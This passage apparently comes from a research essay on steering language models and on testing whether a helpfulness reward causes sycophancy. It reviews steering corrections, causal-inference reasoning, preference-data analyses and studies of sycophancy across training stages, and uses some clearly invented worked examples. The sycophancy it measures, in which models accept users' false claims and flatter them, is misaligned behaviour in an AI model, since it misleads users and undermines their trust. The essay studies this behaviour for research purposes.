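α = G⁻¹w

instead of w. With two vectors whose similarity is 0.7, a request for the first value alone leads to coefficients of 1.96 and −1.37. This resembles the compensated change in attribute weights, but G describes the geometry of the vectors, whereas the compensated change uses the covariance of scores.

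Pan and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter model towards each of four values in answers about climate change. A judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which emphasized a given value more. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer won on the intended value, and spillover is the average share it won on the other three. A share of 50% means no change. For the vectors that gained most, the correction raised the difference between target effect and spillover from 5.9 to 14.0 percentage points.

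However, most of this gain came from suppressing the other values. The target effect rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%, while spillover fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. Before the correction, spillover was already close to the 50% that isolation requires, at least on average. Afterwards, the answers emphasized the other values less than unsteered answers did, so a user who wanted more emphasis on social justice and the same emphasis on economics would have got less emphasis on economics.

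Another family of vectors, extracted by principal component analysis, came closer to changing only the target value. The correction raised the target effect from 53.3% to 57.5% and left average spillover at about 49.5%. But spillover differed between targets, at 41.4% for one and 54.9% for another, and when social justice was the target, the other values gained more than it did.

The correction needs no training and had little effect on fluency, though it slightly increased perplexity. Its benefit was smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model, where the first family of vectors improved from 1.0 to 3.4 points. Instructing the 3-billion-parameter model to emphasise a value gave 16.9 points, which was not significantly different from 14.0.

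In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) change ordinary steering in two ways. They convert the hidden state to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis, which makes the steering vectors orthogonal. They also set each coordinate to a chosen level instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. They measure interference by varying the strength of a second trait and calculating the standard deviation of the first trait's score. For highly correlated pairs, the standard deviation fell from 1.508 with ordinary steering to 0.827 with both changes.

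Setting levels without making the vectors orthogonal gave 0.975 for the trait steered first and 0.355 for the trait steered second, an average of 0.665. Setting levels therefore seems to account for most of the improvement. Making the vectors orthogonal removes the effect of steering order. In one detailed comparison, combining set levels with orthogonal vectors gave a lower peak effect than ordinary steering. On three benchmarks, the combined method scored between 1 and 5.5 points below the version without orthogonal vectors.

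Ogasawara and colleagues' example of warmth and sycophancy shows how much interference can remain. An unsteered Llama 2 7B chose the sycophantic answer in 85% of test questions and the warm answer in 61.5%. Steering against sycophancy reduced these figures to 46% and 26.5%. Adding ordinary steering towards warmth raised warmth only to 30%, with sycophancy at 51.5%. The combined method reached 43% for warmth at the same level of sycophancy, still well below the original 61.5%. The interference was mostly one-way, since steering towards warmth alone hardly affected sycophancy. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some of their training examples showed both traits at once, and almost none of the examples' hidden states fell in the region for warmth without sycophancy.

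## What a changed weight can show about the origin of a trait

An isolation test shows what else changes when a user moves one setting. Suppose a team runs the test and finds that raising the helpfulness weight makes its model accept more of its users' mistakes. This result falls well short of supporting the trait attribution that the reward for helpfulness made the model sycophantic. The table lists four claims the team could make, from weakest to strongest. Each needs additional evidence beyond that required for the claims above it.

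| Claim | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Raising the helpfulness setting makes this model accept more mistakes | Repeated measurements at several settings, on the same prompts |
| Helpfulness is responsible, and not something that rises with it, such as length | Comparisons that change length without the helpfulness weight, and the helpfulness weight without length |
| The reward for helpfulness made this model sycophantic during its training | Sycophancy before reward optimisation, and a second training run without that reward |
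| The same reward would make a model trained with fixed weights sycophantic | Separately trained models at several fixed weights |

### Changing one cause at a time

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation helps explain why the effect of changing a setting might not be caused by the attribute the setting names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* says roughly that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. A barometer falls before a storm, but moving its needle by hand doesn't bring one, because low air pressure causes both. The "right way" also excludes changes that affect E by a route that bypasses C. For example, giving patients a drug in a trial may help them recover through a placebo effect, even when the drug itself does nothing.

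In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines define an intervention on X as a direct cause of X and of nothing else. They also mention "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables together, as when someone reaching for one knob also turns the one next to it. Changing an attribute weight is often a fat-hand intervention. It changes the probability of whole responses, and those with high helpfulness scores may also be longer, warmer and less likely to contradict the user. If the weights must sum to one, raising one also lowers at least one other.

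Helpfulness may have its effect partly through some of these accompanying changes. For example, an explanation can be more helpful because it is longer, and if the extra length leads to more agreement, length is a step between helpfulness and agreement. In that case, a team should leave the effect of length in if it wants to know whether helpfulness leads to agreement by any route, and try to remove it if it wants to know whether the helpfulness score rewards agreement itself.

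Whether one attribute directly causes another also depends on which variables the team considers. In Woodward's definition, which Eberhardt quotes, x is a direct cause of z relative to a set of variables if an intervention on x can change z while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. A team that holds only length fixed might find that helpfulness directly increases agreement. If it also held warmth fixed, the effect might disappear.

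The instruction to raise helpfulness is ambiguous. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, whose two main components are high-density lipoprotein, which protects against heart disease, and low-density lipoprotein, which contributes to it. The effect of changing the total therefore depends on which component changes. A helpfulness score has the same problem, because it can rise by a point when a response becomes more accurate, adds a useful example or endorses the user's opinion.

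The weight is a number that someone sets, so changing it is a valid intervention on the weight. If a developer raises the weight on a score and reruns training with everything else the same, and the policy then accepts more false claims, the larger weight caused the increase. This is true whatever the score measures, and it may be all the developer needs to know to reject the new weight.

A score's effect on a trait does not show that the concept the score is named after has the same effect. For example, two scores called helpfulness could have opposite effects on sycophancy if one were based on HelpSteer2's guidelines, which penalise uncorrected false premises, and the other on the crowdworkers' choices that Sharma and colleagues analysed in 2023.

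Changing a weight also leaves the other influences on a response in place. Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish assigning people an income, which cuts its link to their education and background, from adding $10,000 a year to what they already earn. Raising a weight is more like adding the $10,000, because a response's helpfulness still depends on the prompt and on the reference policy's tendencies. For instance, hard questions may make responses both less helpful and more likely to accept a mistake. Such questions could entirely account for a correlation between helpfulness and agreement at one setting, so the team has to compare different settings on the same prompts.

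### Dividing an eight-point rise

In this invented example, a model accepts 30% of the false claims in a set of test prompts. When the team raises the helpfulness weight, the model accepts 38% and its responses become 25% longer. The team then resets the helpfulness weight and raises the verbosity weight until responses are again 25% longer.

| Change to the settings | Change in length | False claims accepted |
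|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% |
| Higher helpfulness weight | +25% | 38% |
| Higher verbosity weight | +25% | 36% |
| Higher helpfulness weight, with verbosity weight lowered to keep length constant | 0 | not yet measured |

The verbosity weight produced six of the eight points without any increase in the helpfulness weight, which weakens the case that raters' approval of agreement explains the whole rise. The remaining two points suggest that the helpfulness weight has an effect that the extra length from the verbosity weight does not. That effect could be agreement that raters rewarded, a warmer tone, or a different kind of extra length.

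The last possibility matters because two responses with the same word count can be long for different reasons. The verbosity weight might add padding that repeats the user's premise, while the helpfulness weight might add steps and examples. If repeating the premise makes the model more likely to accept it, the six points overstate how much of the helpfulness weight's effect came from length.

Subtracting six from eight also assumes that the effects add, so that the helpfulness weight's effects other than length raise acceptance by two points at any length. The team has observed these other effects only in longer responses. If they raised acceptance from 30% to 36% without any extra length, then length and the other effects would mostly be making the model accept the same claims, and two points would greatly understate what the other effects can do alone. If acceptance stayed at 30%, the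 other effects would add two points only in combination with extra length.

The table's missing row, which describes a compensated change, would help separate these cases. A result of 32% would fit the assumption that the effects add. The team would still have to check correctness and any other attribute it wanted to hold fixed.

A difference of two percentage points is also hard to measure. With 1,000 independent responses at each setting, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 36% and 38% is about ±4.2 points, before counting variation between training runs.

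### Checks on the remaining effect

One check is to add a placebo attribute, a score that should be unrelated to agreement, such as a random number assigned to each response. The team trains the model with a weight for this score too, then raises that weight by the same amount. If acceptance again rises by two points, the cause may be the training procedure or the unusual numbers in the prompt. Several placebo attributes are better than one, because they show how much acceptance varies when the named attribute is irrelevant.

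The randomly chosen values that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested are similar to placebos, though not true ones. Their effects went in both directions, so a rise after emphasising a single value could easily have come from the particular instructions written for it.

If the team matched the lengths and chose the weights on one set of prompts, it should also measure acceptance on held-out prompts with different topics and kinds of mistakes. The mix of prompts can have a large effect. Across 14 models with no user profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found inappropriate agreement in 34.2% of responses when users signalled little openness to disagreement, and 14.0% when they signalled a lot. A change in the mix could therefore hide the whole eight-point rise or produce one like it.

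Some of the new prompts should contain true claims. If the model accepts more true claims as well as more false ones, it has become more agreeable in general. If it accepts more false claims but not more true ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

A null result is also ambiguous. Suppose the team lowers the helpfulness weight and the model still accepts 30% of false claims. The change may not have affected the policy, which the team can check by seeing whether measured helpfulness fell. Two effects may also have cancelled, for example if a less friendly tone made corrections more common but shorter responses left more of them out. Eberhardt and Scheines assume that causal paths do not cancel, but nothing guarantees that this holds in a language model. Another attribute's score might also reward agreement and so sustain the behaviour.

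Because an adjustable model uses one network for every weight, flattery it learned while training at a helpfulness weight of 0.9 could persist at a weight of 0.1. Lowering the weight would then leave the sycophancy unchanged, even though the reward for helpfulness had produced it.

### Evidence from preference data

Changing a weight in the prompt does not change the training run that produced the model. To find out whether the reward for helpfulness caused sycophancy, researchers have to study the training signal, or change it and retrain the model.

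The 2023 analysis by Sharma and colleagues pointed to a human preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues have since worked out when such a preference produces a reward that favours agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two kinds of response. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs, are positive.

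A majority of votes for agreement is not enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which explains the mistake unusually well. They choose agreement in about 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds is nevertheless

0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09,

so the learned reward slightly favours correction. Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore give the wrong sign for the reward.

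Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions are the cause, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses, but they have not tested this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preference for agreement in three public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' judgements of helpfulness, Chatbot Arena has votes from users of an open website, and Community Alignment has choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded each response on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred response was more or less agreeable than the rejected one.

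| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall differences include cases where the user was right, so they don't measure sycophancy. The last column is more relevant, and the datasets differ there. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could learn to favour agreement in moral disputes, while one trained on Community Alignment might learn a slight preference against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they haven't shown that either would happen.

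### Experiments that changed the reward

The same researchers did change the reward in their experiment with an AI judge, which comes closer to testing whether a reward produces the trait. They selected their 20 values from 3,602 candidates and used Claude Opus to write two grading rubrics for the judge per value, one that emphasised the value and one that suppressed it. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics and tested every model on the same 3,328 prompts.

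After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the emphasised rubrics, 36.93% with the suppressed ones and 37.89% with a neutral judge. The gap between emphasised and suppressed rubrics grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. Since each pair shared a starting model and training method, this is good evidence that the judge's instructions affected the trait.

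The experiment is weaker evidence about the named values than about the scores named after them. The request to write the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A rubric that valued harmony but required factual corrections might have had a different effect.

Models trained to suppress these values still agreed inappropriately in almost 37% of cases, so most of the behaviour must have come from elsewhere, possibly from the model's earlier training or from something that all the judges rewarded. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can increase sycophancy by a few points in one small model, with values chosen to make an effect likely.

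Policies trained on Liu and colleagues' edited reward model received lower sycophancy ratings than those trained on the original, but their responses were also shorter. Training on the original reward increased Qwen3-4B's average response from 274 words to 331, while training on the edited reward increased it only to 285. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average rose from 301 words to 318 with the original reward and fell to 291 with the edited one.

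This has the same problem as raising the helpfulness weight in the invented example. The edit could have reduced sycophancy directly, or the shorter responses could have contributed. The method can also correct one attribute at a time, so training one policy with only the sycophancy correction and another with only the length correction would help separate the two explanations.

### Sycophancy before reward optimisation

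If a reward produced a trait, the trait should be stronger after reward optimisation than before. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this with three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of training. They compared the checkpoints from before and after preference alignment, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. All three developers used direct preference optimisation or a variant of it, so there was no separate reward model.

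The researchers used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. A test by Perez and colleagues measures agreement with users' opinions, and a score of 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users or accepting their framing of a question. The table gives the percentages before and after preference alignment.

| Model | SycEval | Opinions | Social sycophancy |
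|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Sycophancy rose by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, but the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on social sycophancy, which was between 41% and 53% in the three base models. Preference alignment therefore cannot have produced most of the trait in these models.

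Later training can also affect a trait. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for passing correctness checks. If such a stage can increase agreement, a reward can affect a trait it doesn't measure.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's hidden state that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Steering along it changed the model's behaviour, though in OLMo 3 it reduced sycophancy more reliably than it increased it. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. For every model, the top four datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, which also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference alignment. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not retrain any model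 without those datasets.

In the preference data for all three families, preferred responses scored higher on the sycophancy direction than rejected ones. Preferences could also have influenced the models earlier, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference alignment. A new model may learn sycophancy by imitating responses that another model's reward encouraged. The three models are also small, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

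These findings are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' results, in which reward models scored agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. They still found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than in the corresponding fine-tuned model. The net effect seems to depend on the reward, the prompts and the starting model.

A team with an adjustable model should therefore measure sycophancy in the reference policy first. In another invented example, the reference policy accepts 27% of false claims and the trained model accepts 30%. Reward optimisation has added a net three percentage points, even if changing the helpfulness weight afterwards can shift acceptance by eight. To attribute those three points to the helpfulness score, the team would have to train again from the same reference policy without that score, using several seeds for each version.

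### Predicting models with fixed weights

The strongest claim is about a different model, which a developer trains with a single set of weights. The most direct way to test it is to train separate models at a few fixed weights and check whether the adjustable model predicted how often they accept false claims. The table shows three possible outcomes, again with invented numbers.

| False claims accepted at a helpfulness weight of | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
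|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable model | 30% | 34% | 38% |
| Fixed-weight models, if the prediction succeeds | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed-weight models, if it predicts the change but not the level | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Fixed-weight models, if it fails | 34% | 34% | 34% |

If the prediction succeeds, the team can use the adjustable model to estimate the effect of weights between those it tested. If only the level of sycophancy is wrong, the weight has the predicted effect, but training a single network to handle every setting seems to have added ten points of sycophancy. If acceptance is the same at every fixed weight, the adjustable model may have learned to associate a high helpfulness number with agreement, even though rewarding helpfulness more strongly does not itself increase agreement.

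The fixed-weight models should start from the same reference policy and use the same prompts, reward model and KL penalty. Otherwise, a difference in any of these could explain a failed prediction. Repeating the test with another starting model would show whether the result generalises. It might not, since Yang and colleagues found that preference alignment raised agreement with opinions by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 but left it unchanged in SmolLM3.

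Existing comparisons between merged and separately trained models don't settle the matter, because they mostly report scores on the rewards used in training. Researchers who still have both sets of models could, without further training, test them on prompts that contain a user's mistake.
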